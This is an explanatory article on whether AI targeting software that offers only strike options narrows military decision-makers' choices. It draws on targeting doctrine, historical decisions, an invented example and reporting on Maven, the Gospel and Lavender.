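# Targeting systems that offer only strikes, and what happens to the alternatives

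## What is a strike-only option set?

A strike-only option set is a set of choices in which every entry is a target or a way of attacking one. Armed forces use software to search for targets, and some of that software also proposes how to attack them. A person then approves or refuses each proposal. Waiting, watching for longer, capturing someone, issuing a warning or jamming a radio may also be lawful and possible, but a strike-only set leaves them out. The dispute is over whether that omission changes what people decide, and how to tell if it does.

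In this invented example, which is simpler than any real system, an officer in an operations centre at two in the morning sees three vehicles on a screen, ranked by software: a pickup beside a warehouse, a lorry on a coast road and a van under some trees. Each has two buttons, "approve" and "next". "Approve" passes the vehicle to an aircraft that will attack it. "Next" shows the vehicle below, returning to the pickup after the van. The officer can choose which vehicle to attack, but the screen has no option to attack none of them. If she would rather keep a drone over the warehouse until daylight to see who comes out, she has to arrange it by telephone.

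Her option set is the actions that a screen, briefing or order presents to her as available when she decides. This screen presents three. Her consideration set is the actions she actually thinks about before choosing, which may be different. She might approve the strike on the pickup without ever considering the van. She might also remember, unprompted, that a patrol two kilometres away could stop the lorry and arrest the driver. Most of the argument about strike-only lists is over how often people consider options that the screen leaves out.

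The software behind the screen is an AI decision-support system. It analyses data and gives a person findings, predictions or recommendations, and the person still decides. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, written for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Arthur Holland Michel insists that even someone who does exactly what the system proposes has made a decision. That helps to settle who is responsible for the strike, but not what the person had in mind at the time.

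Each line on the screen is a target nomination, a proposal to consider a person, place or object for possible attack. Calling something a target does not commit anyone to striking it. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) defines a target as something that performs a function for the adversary and that commanders are considering for "possible engagement or action". NATO's *AJP-3.9* is broader and includes any area, object, person or group against which forces can use lethal or non-lethal means to produce an effect. (The United States has entered a reservation because its definition is narrower.) Under either definition, listing three vehicles only puts them up for consideration. The invented list is strike-only because its "approve" button can only send an aircraft to attack.

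### From finding a vehicle to assessing a strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out six steps for targets that turn up during an operation. In the find step, sensors detect something and analysts judge whether it might be a target. The fix step confirms what it is and where. In the track step, someone follows its movement. Most of the staff work happens in the target step, when people check the proposal against the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimate the damage to civilians and their property, draw up ways to engage the target, and pick one. In the last two steps, forces engage the target, then assess the result and may recommend a second attack. The U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023) condenses the process into four steps (decide, detect, deliver, assess) and covers both lethal and nonlethal effects.

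The Joint Chiefs of Staff include decisions on "whether and how to engage" in this sequence, and the find step has several outcomes that involve no strike. If analysts cannot tell what they have found, they keep looking. If it is not a target, they discard it or put it on the no-strike list. If it can wait, they hand it to the slower process for planned targets. By the target step, the wording has changed to a decision to engage "in some manner". Staff can still stop a strike then if the target fails a legal check or falls under a restriction, but the purpose of the step is to choose a means of engagement.

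The invented screen belongs to the target step. If software feeds detections straight to it, whether anyone has used the earlier exits depends on people the officer cannot see. The steps can also be compressed without AI. The same doctrine notes that one aircraft with both sensors and weapons may carry out the whole sequence by itself, with much shorter coordination and approval.

### Three ways an alternative disappears

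Suppose keeping the drone over the warehouse until daylight was a sensible choice that night. It can be missing from the option set in three ways, and each leaves different evidence.

The option to keep observing may never have existed. Holland Michel describes a chain in which one system identifies a threat, another draws up a plan to engage it and another works out the weapon. No system in such a chain has the task of proposing more observation, so nobody removed that option and no log records that it is missing. The ICRC, in its own remarks on the report, gives an example of a system's output: the system is 85% confident that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank, and the best course of action is to strike it with long-range artillery. An officer can dispute the 85%, but the output doesn't include waiting as an option for her to consider.

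Software or staff may instead have generated the option and then filtered it out. A planning tool might draw up eight courses of action for the warehouse, including a night of observation, score them all on speed and display the top three. Such tools are meant to filter, because staff can't read hundreds of entries. In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026) gives an example from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team used an AI system to watch a hotel's cameras. One of their opponents left by a side exit with his head down and a simple disguise, and the system ranked that camera's feed below more confident matches elsewhere. When another sensor suggested that the man had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. The ranking hid a lead rather than a course of action, but the mechanism is the same. The example is mildly encouraging because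 the footage still existed and a person with a reason to look could find it, which would not be possible with an option that was never generated.

A system can also display a non-strike option that the officer cannot reach in time. For example, a "hold" button might be behind two menus when the officer has ninety seconds before the aircraft has to turn for home. Talbert writes of non-strike options that are "present only nominally", with so little time that approval becomes a formality. He has in mind press reports about the Israeli system Lavender, which he calls politically contested. An inspector with a screenshot would record that an alternative was offered, and would need the timings to see that nobody could have used it.

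### The triage trap and automation bias

Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, calls the wider pattern the triage trap, in which a workflow built around AI determines which options reach a commander before the commander begins to weigh them. Doctrine on command covers who may decide and how far down the ranks that authority goes, but Talbert criticizes it for assuming that whoever decides can see the options.

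Holland Michel distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. In automation bias the commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the system recommended it, whereas in the triage trap the other targets never appear. His example of automation bias is from Iraq in 2003, when Patriot missile crews trusted the system's automated threat classifications over human observations that contradicted them, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. The loss of Iran Air 655 in 1988 looks similar in his account, because the crew that fired on the airliner had transponder information identifying it as civilian, and stress and overload seem to have kept them from using it.

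The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training people to be sceptical of a machine may help them discount a bad recommendation, but it is much less clear that scepticism about the pickup would make anyone think of the patrol. To address the triage trap, Talbert wants doctrine to require systems to show what they now suppress, along with some checks on the approving officer.

Still, the line between an absent option and a badly weighed one is less clear than he suggests. An option that is "present only nominally" does appear, so his strict definition excludes it from the trap, yet he counts it. It is also unclear whether absence and bad weighing are separate errors. An officer who concludes that waiting cannot be worth much because the list omits it has given too much weight to the machine's output, in this case to an omission. One way to sort such cases is by what changes the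 decision. The problem was the weighing if more time or better training is enough to make officers choose to wait, and the list if they do so only once waiting appears on the screen.

The triage trap also differs slightly from a strike-only list. Talbert wants systems to display competing hypotheses, uncertainty and "alternative targets". The invented screen already shows two alternative targets. He mentions options other than a strike once in his article, in the passage on Lavender. A system could satisfy much of his demand and still offer the officer only targets to strike.

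Talbert offers argument, the exercise and the Patriot case as evidence, but no measurements. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) go further and write that early deployments in intelligence and surveillance work have already "demonstrated" a narrowing of perceived choices before any human review, but they name no deployment and give no figures. Holland Michel states that systems that take over the search for information or the evaluation of options reduce people's grasp of the full range open to them, citing a single 2018 conference paper. The claim is plausible, but agreement among the three publications adds little support because none presents its own measurements.

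### When is an unlisted option unavailable?

The officer can refuse every strike the system offers, and if she does, no aircraft attacks. But she can't use the system to order anything else. If she presses "next" three times, she rejects the pickup, the lorry and the van, and the warehouse still goes unwatched, because continued observation needs a drone, a crew and somebody's permission to keep them there. The ICRC worries about systems that leave a person only the choice of approving or rejecting a proposed plan.

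Some options are unavailable whatever the screen shows. If an operator's orders rule out capture, or the nearest patrol is two hours away, she could not use a "capture" button. In missile defence, with seconds to impact, waiting is not a useful alternative, and Talbert accepts that machines may have to act at their own speed there. In those situations, a strike-only list accurately describes the available options.

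The harder cases are the ones where she has both the authority and the means. A list can still put an option out of reach if there is too little time for it, as when the telephone call takes six minutes and the aircraft has fuel for four. The same can happen if she does not think of an option, such as the patrol. She could complain about the lack of time the next morning, but she could hardly complain about overlooking the patrol, because she would not know that she had. So a reasonable test is that an unlisted option counts as available only if she is allowed to take it, could set it in motion before the listed one lapses, and would think of it without a prompt.

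That last condition will vary from person to person. A commentary in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, cites the psychologist Gary Klein, whose research found that experienced leaders recognise a pattern and respond to it rather than comparing lists of options. On that account, a veteran who has seen a hundred market deliveries may hold fire on the pickup no matter what buttons she has. But recognition depends on what is in view. If the software has already marked the pickup as a target, she may recognise it as one, and her experience would then make her quicker to approve the strike.

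### Telling the list apart from the orders

An approved strike does not show that the strike-only list influenced the officer's decision, because the officer's commander may already have wanted strikes. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, the commander issues guidance on priorities, criteria for urgent targets and the actions forces may take against them before any particular vehicle appears. The U.S. Army likewise puts "decide" before "detect" in its targeting process. Talbert also blames institutions first, arguing that doctrine, command climate and the way superiors judge performance narrow the options, and that AI makes this happen fast. If he is right, the strike-only list is partly a result of these institutional pressures, and adding a button for a non-strike option would change less than its designers hoped.

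Military staff can also stop asking whether to strike when no list is involved. Holland Michel notes that staff who match weapons to targets may adjust a strike plan until the software's estimate of civilian harm comes down. They may do this in good faith, and the strike may be less harmful as a result. But time spent improving the plan can keep them from asking whether to carry it out. He cites American military assessments of two strikes in Syria in 2017, which illustrate the risk but don't show how common it is.

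An experiment could separate the effect of the list from the effect of the orders by varying each while holding the other fixed. Suppose three groups of 100 officers have the same intelligence, orders and time limit. One group gets no list, one gets the strike-only list, and one gets that list with "keep watching" added. To use invented numbers, suppose 30 officers without a list choose to keep watching. If 29 of those with the strike-only list do the same, the list had almost no effect. If only 12 do, the list stopped about 18 officers in 100 from choosing to watch. If 45 choose to watch when the list includes that option, listing it made watching more common than it was with no list, which might be good or bad depending on what was in the warehouse. The experiment would then be repeated under orders that press for strikes. If only 5 officers without a list chose to watch under those orders,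 the orders alone would have been enough to turn nearly all of them away from watching.

The experimenters would also need to ask the officers afterwards which options they had thought about. An officer who considered the drone and rejected it has exercised judgement, while one who never thought of it has not, and both press the same button. (Asking beforehand would spoil the test, because the question is itself a prompt.)

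Records from real operations could help, though less. Researchers could count how often officers ordered something the screen did not list, before and after a system arrived, while the rules of engagement stayed the same. But new software often arrives together with new orders and a faster tempo, which makes its effect hard to isolate. A high approval rate is also ambiguous. It could mean that an officer approved everything without looking, or that careful analysts had already discarded every doubtful vehicle in the find step. Researchers would therefore need records of the discards as well as the approvals.

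## What alternatives to a strike do military planners have?

What an officer loses when her screen offers only strikes depends on what a staff would have offered her without it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define targeting as choosing and ranking targets and "matching the appropriate response to them". On paper, those responses include bombing, cyber operations, seizing an armed group's money and talking to its more moderate leaders. The Joint Chiefs also want staffs to start from the effect the commander needs, and they warn against "simply servicing a list of targets".

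The armed forces revise these manuals every few years and don't publish all of them. The newest public edition of the American joint targeting manual, JP 3-60, dates from 28 September 2018. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart from March 2025, lists JP 3-60 as current but gives no edition date, and only holders of a military access card can open the linked text, so a newer edition may exist. The current joint planning manual, JP 5-0, dates from December 2020 and was later amended. NATO's AJP-3.9 dates from November 2021 and the U.S. Army's FM 3-60 from August 2023.

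### Nonlethal responses

The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to consider every type of engagement and not to "arbitrarily exclude any capability" that could produce the intended effect. They also say that commanders shouldn't limit nonlethal action to cases where the rules forbid lethal force, and that nonlethal action will usually be the main feasible option in stability operations or disaster relief. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) puts more emphasis on the full range of capabilities than the previous edition did.

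Nonlethal actions can still cause harm. NATO gives the example of an information campaign that sets off a riot in which people die. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes to Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes capabilities, which it calls "kinetic" or "non-kinetic," from effects, which it calls "lethal" or "non-lethal." Under that usage, a cyber operation that opened a dam's gates would be non-kinetic but could still drown people.

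Practice seems to lag behind the manuals. Salas, then a serving major, wrote in *Integrating Lethal and Nonlethal Effects* (2017) that the joint force had historically concentrated on physical effects and that its targeting method had not caught up with its capabilities. NATO concedes that its work on integrating "cognitive effects", meaning changes in how people think and behave, is "still in its infancy". Germany entered a reservation to the 2021 edition because that edition limits targets to the adversary, whereas the German understanding covers every actor in the commander's plan. A neutral mayor whom a staff might want to win over counts as a target under the German definition but not under the 2021 edition.

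Some officers would change the vocabulary of targeting. *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* keeps the six phases of joint targeting but replaces "target development" with "entity development" and "targeting guidance" with "engagement guidance". Planners may think of more responses to an "entity" than to a "target", though this is a guess.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff illustrate the mixing of lethal and nonlethal means with a 2003 operation in Afghanistan's Sami Ghar mountains. Radio broadcasts warned civilians to stay away, and teams put up posters and met local leaders. On the night of 16 September, an AC-130 gunship attacked and killed eight fighters. Aid packages, medical help and rebuilding followed. In this account, the task force had chosen the target for a lethal strike before the nonlethal work began. That work may well have saved lives, but it supported the strike and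 was not an alternative to it.

Waiting fits the targeting process even less well. When staff analyse capabilities, they pair assets with a target's weak points, test whether each pairing is feasible and estimate its effects. Jamming can be paired with a target this way. Waiting involves no asset to pair with the target, so it normally comes up as a refusal or a delay, without an estimate of what it would achieve. Capture fits better. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a variant of the process with the steps find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse and disseminate, and the "exploit" step gives staff a reason to want prisoners, papers and phones.

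### How different do courses of action have to be?

A planning staff prepares courses of action for the whole operation before anyone draws up a target list. The edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* that replaced the 2011 edition added a requirement that the major commands give the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs "multiple feasible options".

Joint planners check that each course of action is adequate (it would accomplish the mission), feasible with the time and forces available, acceptable in cost and risk, complete, and distinguishable from the others. Plans can be distinguishable because they differ in their main effort, their sequence, their use of reserves or the mechanism by which they succeed. None of these tests requires planners to include an option without an attack. A staff could propose three plans, one to bomb a warehouse from the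 air, one to shell it and one to raid it with explosives, and they would pass as distinguishable.

The adequacy test can remove a non-strike alternative before anyone compares it with the rest. Watching a warehouse until dawn fails the test if the mission is to destroy the rockets inside, but it may pass if the mission is to stop rockets from reaching the coast. A checkpoint on the coast road may then pass too. Whoever writes the mission statement therefore rules many options in or out, often without intending to.

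### One warehouse, from nomination to two in the morning

Suppose six weeks before the officer's night shift, analysts suspect that the warehouse holds rockets. The warehouse enters deliberate targeting, the slower process for planned targets.

The broadest decision about whether to strike belongs to the commander's guidance, which comes before any target is chosen. The Joint Chiefs of Staff point out that not every military operation needs joint targeting, so a commander who can reach the objective another way does not have to start a target list.

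Analysts then nominate the warehouse as a target and compile a folder on it. Intelligence agencies may be asked to check whether the building is what the analysts think it is, but their answers don't bind the commander. A validation board, or a similar body, decides whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. This determines whether the military may strike the warehouse, which is a narrower question than whether it should. If the warehouse passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if limits apply to it.

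The restricted list holds valid targets that forces may attack only under stated conditions, such as avoiding cluster munitions or consulting a particular agency first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of mobile phone towers that the enemy uses and friendly forces also need. The no-strike list holds things that are not targets, including hospitals, schools, religious sites, embassies of countries outside the conflict and anything else that international law or the rules of engagement protect. In the warehouse example, a clinic next door would go on the no-strike list, and the warehouse might go on the restricted list with a ban on attacks during clinic hours. Such a ban makes forces wait even though nobody proposed waiting. Otherwise both lists remove strike options without adding alternatives, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest that commanders consider nonlethal means when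 a restriction rules out lethal ones.

A no-strike list also has to be up to date. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that July that none of the databases used to check the target had the embassy's correct location; the embassy had moved about three years earlier. Allies can also disagree about what belongs on the list. Under NATO's text, a hospital that houses an enemy command post stays protected as long as it still treats patients. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that an object is either a military objective or it isn't.

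Next, staff match capabilities to the warehouse. In the guidance, the commander may ask for effects ranging from "influence" and "delay" to "destroy". Staff can consider a roadblock or a cut power line if the commander asks for "delay", but only explosives if the commander asks for "destroy".

The commander then decides on the prioritised list, and can approve, reject or change it. This is the clearest point at which someone with authority can ask whether to strike this particular building. Before engaging a target, the commander should also weigh what intelligence would be lost by striking it. If the warehouse is a good place to watch the enemy come and go, the intelligence agencies can say so, and no other step considers continued observation as directly. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that removing one seemingly isolated target can make a whole list ineffective, so the staff may object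 if the commander removes the warehouse.

If nobody objects but there are more targets than aircraft and the warehouse falls below the cut line, it stays on the joint target list as an unscheduled target. This means it is a known target, but no attack on it is planned in the current cycle.

At two in the morning, drone footage shows a pickup beside the warehouse and men loading long crates. The officer's staff switch to dynamic targeting, which is usually done within the current 24-hour period. They get through the find, fix and track steps quickly because the building already has a target folder. The folder speeds up a strike, but it speeds up other options only if someone has included them.

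Nonlethal options are the most likely to be left out here. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise doing as much coordination and decision-making as possible in advance, which makes an option nobody prepared very hard to produce at short notice. Nonlethal options also tend to show results more slowly. An aircrew can usually see whether a bomb hit, but a message to local leaders may take days, weeks or months to show an effect. Permission can take longer too. NATO notes that cyber operations may need approval from a higher level than operations in other domains, and that the alliance may have no authority over its members' offensive cyber operations. An officer may therefore be unable to get jamming or hacking in time, even though they sound more cautious than a strike.

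For a time-sensitive target, one that poses an imminent danger or offers a valuable and fleeting chance, staff also have to weigh "the danger of not engaging" against the risk to civilians and friendly forces. This comparison is fair, but it includes inaction only as a danger, and nobody has to estimate what they might learn by following the pickup.

In *Maintaining the Purpose of Targeting Products for Effective Execution in the JAGIC*, Rodriguez (2024), an Army warrant officer, complains that leaders sometimes mistake targeting for a purely dynamic process. If he's right, some staffs don't use the weeks when they could arrange a patrol or a search, and are left with only aircraft at the last moment.

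### Was "whether" settled upstream?

Many officers would find the complaint about strike-only lists odd. They would say that someone with more authority, information and time has already decided that force is justified against this enemy in this area, and that the target list has one job within that decision. Other parts of the staff control drones, raids and talks with local leaders, and the commander hears from all of them. On this view, a strike-only list reflects a division of labour, and adding "capture" to the screen would put that option in the wrong place.

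The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) describes a ten-day course with 19 hours of practical exercises. Students spend three hours turning the commander's objectives into targeting guidance. They then analyse an enemy system, build and rank target lists, pair assets with targets, and finish with a seven-hour exercise in briefing a board for approval. No exercise has the stated aim of deciding to leave a target alone. This is unsurprising at a targeting school, and the students also have lessons on the law of war, cyberspace and information operations.

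There is also a practical argument for leaving alternatives off the screen. Suppose the commander has ruled out capture because the road to the warehouse is mined. A screen that offers capture every few minutes wastes the officer's time and encourages her to reopen the question without knowing why the commander closed it. The division-of-labour argument seems close to decisive for a column of tanks in open war, where nobody needs a "keep watching" button for every tank.

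An earlier planning decision is a much weaker justification for a strike when the facts have changed since. In February 1991 American planners had the Amiriyah bunker in Baghdad on their list as a military command post. Civilians had begun sheltering in it at night. Two bombs hit it on 13 February and killed hundreds of them. If the planners were right about the command post, their original judgement may have been defensible, but it relied on information that was out of date. A different cockpit display would not have helped, because the crew could not see inside the bunker. Someone earlier in the chain of decisions needed to keep watching it and reconsider the strike.

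In April 1999, a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia. The bomb hit a passenger train that had come onto the bridge too late for the crew to divert the weapon. The crew could see that a train was now on the bridge, but they came round again and aimed a second bomb at the far end, and it hit the train as well. At least ten people died. A committee that reviewed the bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal recommended no investigation, but its members disagreed over whether the second attack involved recklessness. The planners' decision that the bridge was a proper target was probably sound, but only the crew could decide whether to attack it again with a burning train on it.

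The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept the point in principle. They call combat fluid and want staff to check during execution whether planned targets still serve the objective, so that those that don't can be changed or cancelled. Division of labour is therefore a good defence of a strike-only list as long as new information can reach someone who can act on it. The invented screen fails that test because an officer who sees children climbing into the pickup cannot record it there.

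### Menus that people drew up themselves

Commanders and their advisers also produced lists of attacks long before software did. Three American decisions give some idea of how people decide without it, although all three are famous cases in which presidents had days or months to think.

On the morning of 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He secretly recorded the meetings that followed, and Ernest May and Philip Zelikow published transcripts in *The Kennedy Tapes* (1997). Much of the first meeting was about attacking the missile sites alone, attacking a wider set of targets including airfields, or invading. Secretary of State Dean Rusk also raised a message to Castro. By the end Kennedy was saying that the United States would certainly take out the missiles, and the open question was how much else to hit. General Maxwell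 Taylor had mentioned a naval blockade, but as a way to stop more weapons coming in after the bombing.

That evening the Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, described a course between diplomacy and attack that he said the group had not discussed. It combined a blockade on further offensive weapons with open surveillance of the island. The blockade had been an accessory to the air strike at midday, and by evening it had become an alternative to it. Kennedy settled on a blockade four days later and announced it on 22 October. In a television interview that December he said that if he had had to act in the first 24 hours, he would probably not have chosen as prudently. Besides having more time, he was influenced by the Air Force's warning that even a large attack might miss some of the missiles. Still, the tapes are unusually good evidence because they record what the advisers had in mind before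 anyone knew how the crisis would end.

Officials considered a wide range of options from early on before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The CIA had found the compound in the summer of 2010 and watched it for months. Mark Bowden's *The Finish* and Peter Bergen's *Manhunt*, both published in 2012, reconstruct the debate largely from interviews. The options included flattening the compound with B-2 bombers, firing a small missile from a drone at a tall man who paced in the garden, sending in special forces by helicopter, working with Pakistan, and continuing to watch. Bombing would have killed the women and children inside and perhaps some neighbours, and it might have left no body to identify. Working with Pakistan risked a leak.

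Estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound ran from about 40 to 95 percent. Vice President Biden, by his own account some months later, advised doing more to confirm it first. President Obama ordered the raid, and the team killed bin Laden and four others and carried off computers and papers. By the definitions used here a raid is an attack, and people still dispute whether capture was ever a realistic outcome. But waiting was among the options discussed, so nobody had to remember it unprompted. The evidence is weaker than for the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, because most of it comes from participants who gave their accounts after they knew the raid had worked.

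The options President Trump received before the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani were much more like those on the officer's screen. In late December 2019 a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and military officials gave Trump a set of possible responses. Helene Cooper, Eric Schmitt, Maggie Haberman and colleagues (2020) reported in the *New York Times* that these included strikes on Iranian ships, on missile facilities and on Iranian-backed militias in Iraq. They also reported that officials had added killing Soleimani mainly to make the other options look reasonable, and did not expect Trump to choose it. Trump first chose strikes on a militia. After protesters stormed the grounds of the American embassy in Baghdad, he chose to kill Soleimani, who died in a drone strike on 3 January 2020.

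If the report is right, people put an attack they did not want on the list to steer the choice towards another attack. Whatever their reason, adding it changed what the president could order, so adding entries for show is a risky way to fix a strike-only list.

The account depends on unnamed officials who spoke within days of the strike, some of whom may have wanted to distance themselves from it. NBC News reported later that month that Trump had authorised the killing seven months earlier, on condition that Iran caused an American's death and that he gave final approval. If so, the question of whether to strike had been partly settled long before officials presented the December options. Cooper and colleagues describe only attacks, but officials may also have offered sanctions or a cyber operation that the reporters left out, and we can't tell without the briefing papers.

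## What do AI targeting systems show the person who decides?

A screenshot would show which options a targeting system gave its user, but armed forces hardly ever publish one from a real strike. Public information comes from company websites, demonstrations, officials' descriptions and interviews with people who used the systems. Most of these sources explain the data that go into a system better than the choices it gives the user.

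In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) concede that writing about secret military systems takes some educated guesswork. They complain that journalists often repeat the marketing of Palantir, an American data-analysis company, without checking it. They also argue that a criticism of one military AI system may not hold for another. That is fair, because some of this software finds vehicles in video, some scores people and some pairs targets with aircraft.

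### Maven

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, uses AI to find objects in drone video and other imagery. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main parts: a set of computer-vision models trained on large amounts of footage, and the Maven Smart System, a Palantir display that combines feeds from drones, satellites, radar and text. Military staff use the display to detect threats, track targets and analyse "pattern of life", meaning someone's routine over time. Maven therefore supports long observation, but as a way to build the case for a target.

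*AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Katrina Manson, Bloomberg, 2024) describes how soldiers review what Maven finds. The display draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue boxes around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and operators accept or reject the detections. One targeting officer told Manson that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, against 30 without it, and acted out the work by saying "accept" three times in quick succession. That rate gives him 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes.

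The blue boxes and the option to reject are the only features Manson describes that could lead someone not to strike. Both are useful, but like the "next" button on the invented screen, neither starts any other action. Manson doesn't describe a third choice, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because she was writing about speed and accuracy and had no particular reason to list every button.

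In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated later stages of the process at a Palantir conference. According to press accounts, he turned an object on a map into a detection with a few clicks, moved it into a targeting workflow and had the software match it with ways to attack it. This is the closest public parallel to the invented officer's screen. The accounts mention no option for waiting or capture, but Stanley wanted to show how fast the system was, so he would have had reason to leave out slower options even if the software had them.

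The Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a "program of record" in the same month, a status meant to secure long-term funding. By then American forces were using it in the war with Iran. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Brian Hudson (2026) writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes there, citing a Reuters report. "Supported" could mean that the software found the target, proposed the weapon, or only displayed the mission on a map for staff to follow. The number shows how widely the military uses Maven, but not how many strikes began with a machine's nomination. The Pentagon hasn't published the options that officers saw before strikes in Iran, including the one that hit a school in Minab.

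Maven also reduces the number of people needed for targeting. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of its use by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, reported that a targeting cell of about 20 people could roughly match the output of one with some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A smaller staff is cheaper and harder for an enemy to hit, but it has fewer people who might suggest an alternative to a strike, such as using a nearby patrol. Probasco didn't test whether smaller cells miss more alternatives, and a staff of 2,000 can overlook them too.

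### A detection at Barisha

The record of one strike in which Maven reportedly played a part contains little about what happened between the software's output and the attack. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm worker named Barakat was riding home with two friends. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that most American surveillance was pointed at the compound and that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack, which killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

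In this account Maven produced a detection and a person decided how to respond, so a strike could follow even if the software listed no strike options. The public doesn't know whether the commander saw a marked vehicle on a screen or heard about it over the radio, or whether he considered a warning shot or a roadblock. Listing those alternatives in the software might have changed nothing, since his troops were in the middle of a raid and he may have had very little time. *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in Bureau of AI's incident register, lists the evidence as press reporting only. Maven's role came to light in Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*.

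### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's article, published jointly by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, also tries to measure what happened after the military introduced Maven in one country. According to Manson's book, the system was introduced at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars had been tracking alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven's introduction with the two years after.

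Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives an article's figures for strikes before and after the rollout. Airwars recorded 64 strikes before it and 153 after, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Local sources reported civilian deaths or injuries in roughly one in seven strikes before the rollout and more than one in five after.

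Most of the increase in deaths came from the higher number of strikes. If each strike in the second period had killed as many civilians on average as in the first, about 60 would have died. The higher number of strikes therefore accounts for some 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average toll per strike accounts for the other 19. One strike in seven is only about nine strikes, so a few more or fewer would noticeably change the earlier rate.

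Shabibi doesn't claim that Maven caused the rise. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could produce more strikes and more deaths without new software. The rules changed before the dividing date, so the "before" period probably includes some strikes under the looser rules.

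The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so researchers can't compare assisted strikes with unassisted ones in the same months. Shabibi writes that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible". He makes the narrower claim that he found no evidence for the advocates' view that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The numbers support this claim, but they are also compatible with Maven having prevented some deaths in a campaign that was becoming more violent for other reasons. Asked about the study, a Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted reply includes no figures.

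Manson's book also gives detection rates for the first Maven models, which were below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. Bot Mutiny points out that the article doesn't apply these rates to Somalia, where the military had collected thousands of hours of the drone footage used to train the models.

Even clear evidence that Maven increased strikes would reveal little about the effect of strike-only lists, because Maven could do so by finding more targets while still showing every alternative. The number of captures would be a better measure. Shabibi notes that American forces had carried out special-forces raids and abductions in Somalia for over a decade, alongside drone strikes. But no count of captures before and after December 2017 is public, and even if one were, the looser rules would make it hard to isolate Maven's effect.

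### The Gospel and Lavender

Public accounts of Israel's systems come largely from intelligence personnel who spoke anonymously, and the military disputes much of what they said. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) is the less contested of the two Israeli systems because the military described it on its website in November 2023. It said the system used automatic tools to produce targets quickly. The software extracts current intelligence and gives an analyst a recommendation, which is meant to match the analyst's own identification of the target. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview that a machine generated 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, where the military had previously produced 50 a year.

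*A Mass Assassination Factory* (Abraham, 2023), published in the Israeli–Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, draws on accounts from current and former intelligence personnel. They said that the Gospel recommended buildings and other structures as targets, and that files on potential targets included an estimate of how many civilians an attack would probably kill. One compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. None of these accounts includes a recommendation to watch a building for longer. If staff were judged by the number of targets, choosing to keep watching would have counted against them.

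*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) reports interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. They described a system, also called Lavender, that used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to score each person from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers chose the score above which someone counted as a target. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although he and his colleagues knew that the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

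The officers also described a second program, which they called "Where's Daddy?". It followed marked men and sent an alert when one entered his family home, where the air force often bombed him. The officers waited for a man to go home because he was easier to find there, so his family was in the building when the bomb fell. An interface with a "wait" button could have the same result if the only purpose of waiting is to make the strike easier.

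The Israeli military denied most of this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people forces may attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. In a fuller statement in June 2024, it said its tools, including the Gospel, help analysts but do not choose targets.

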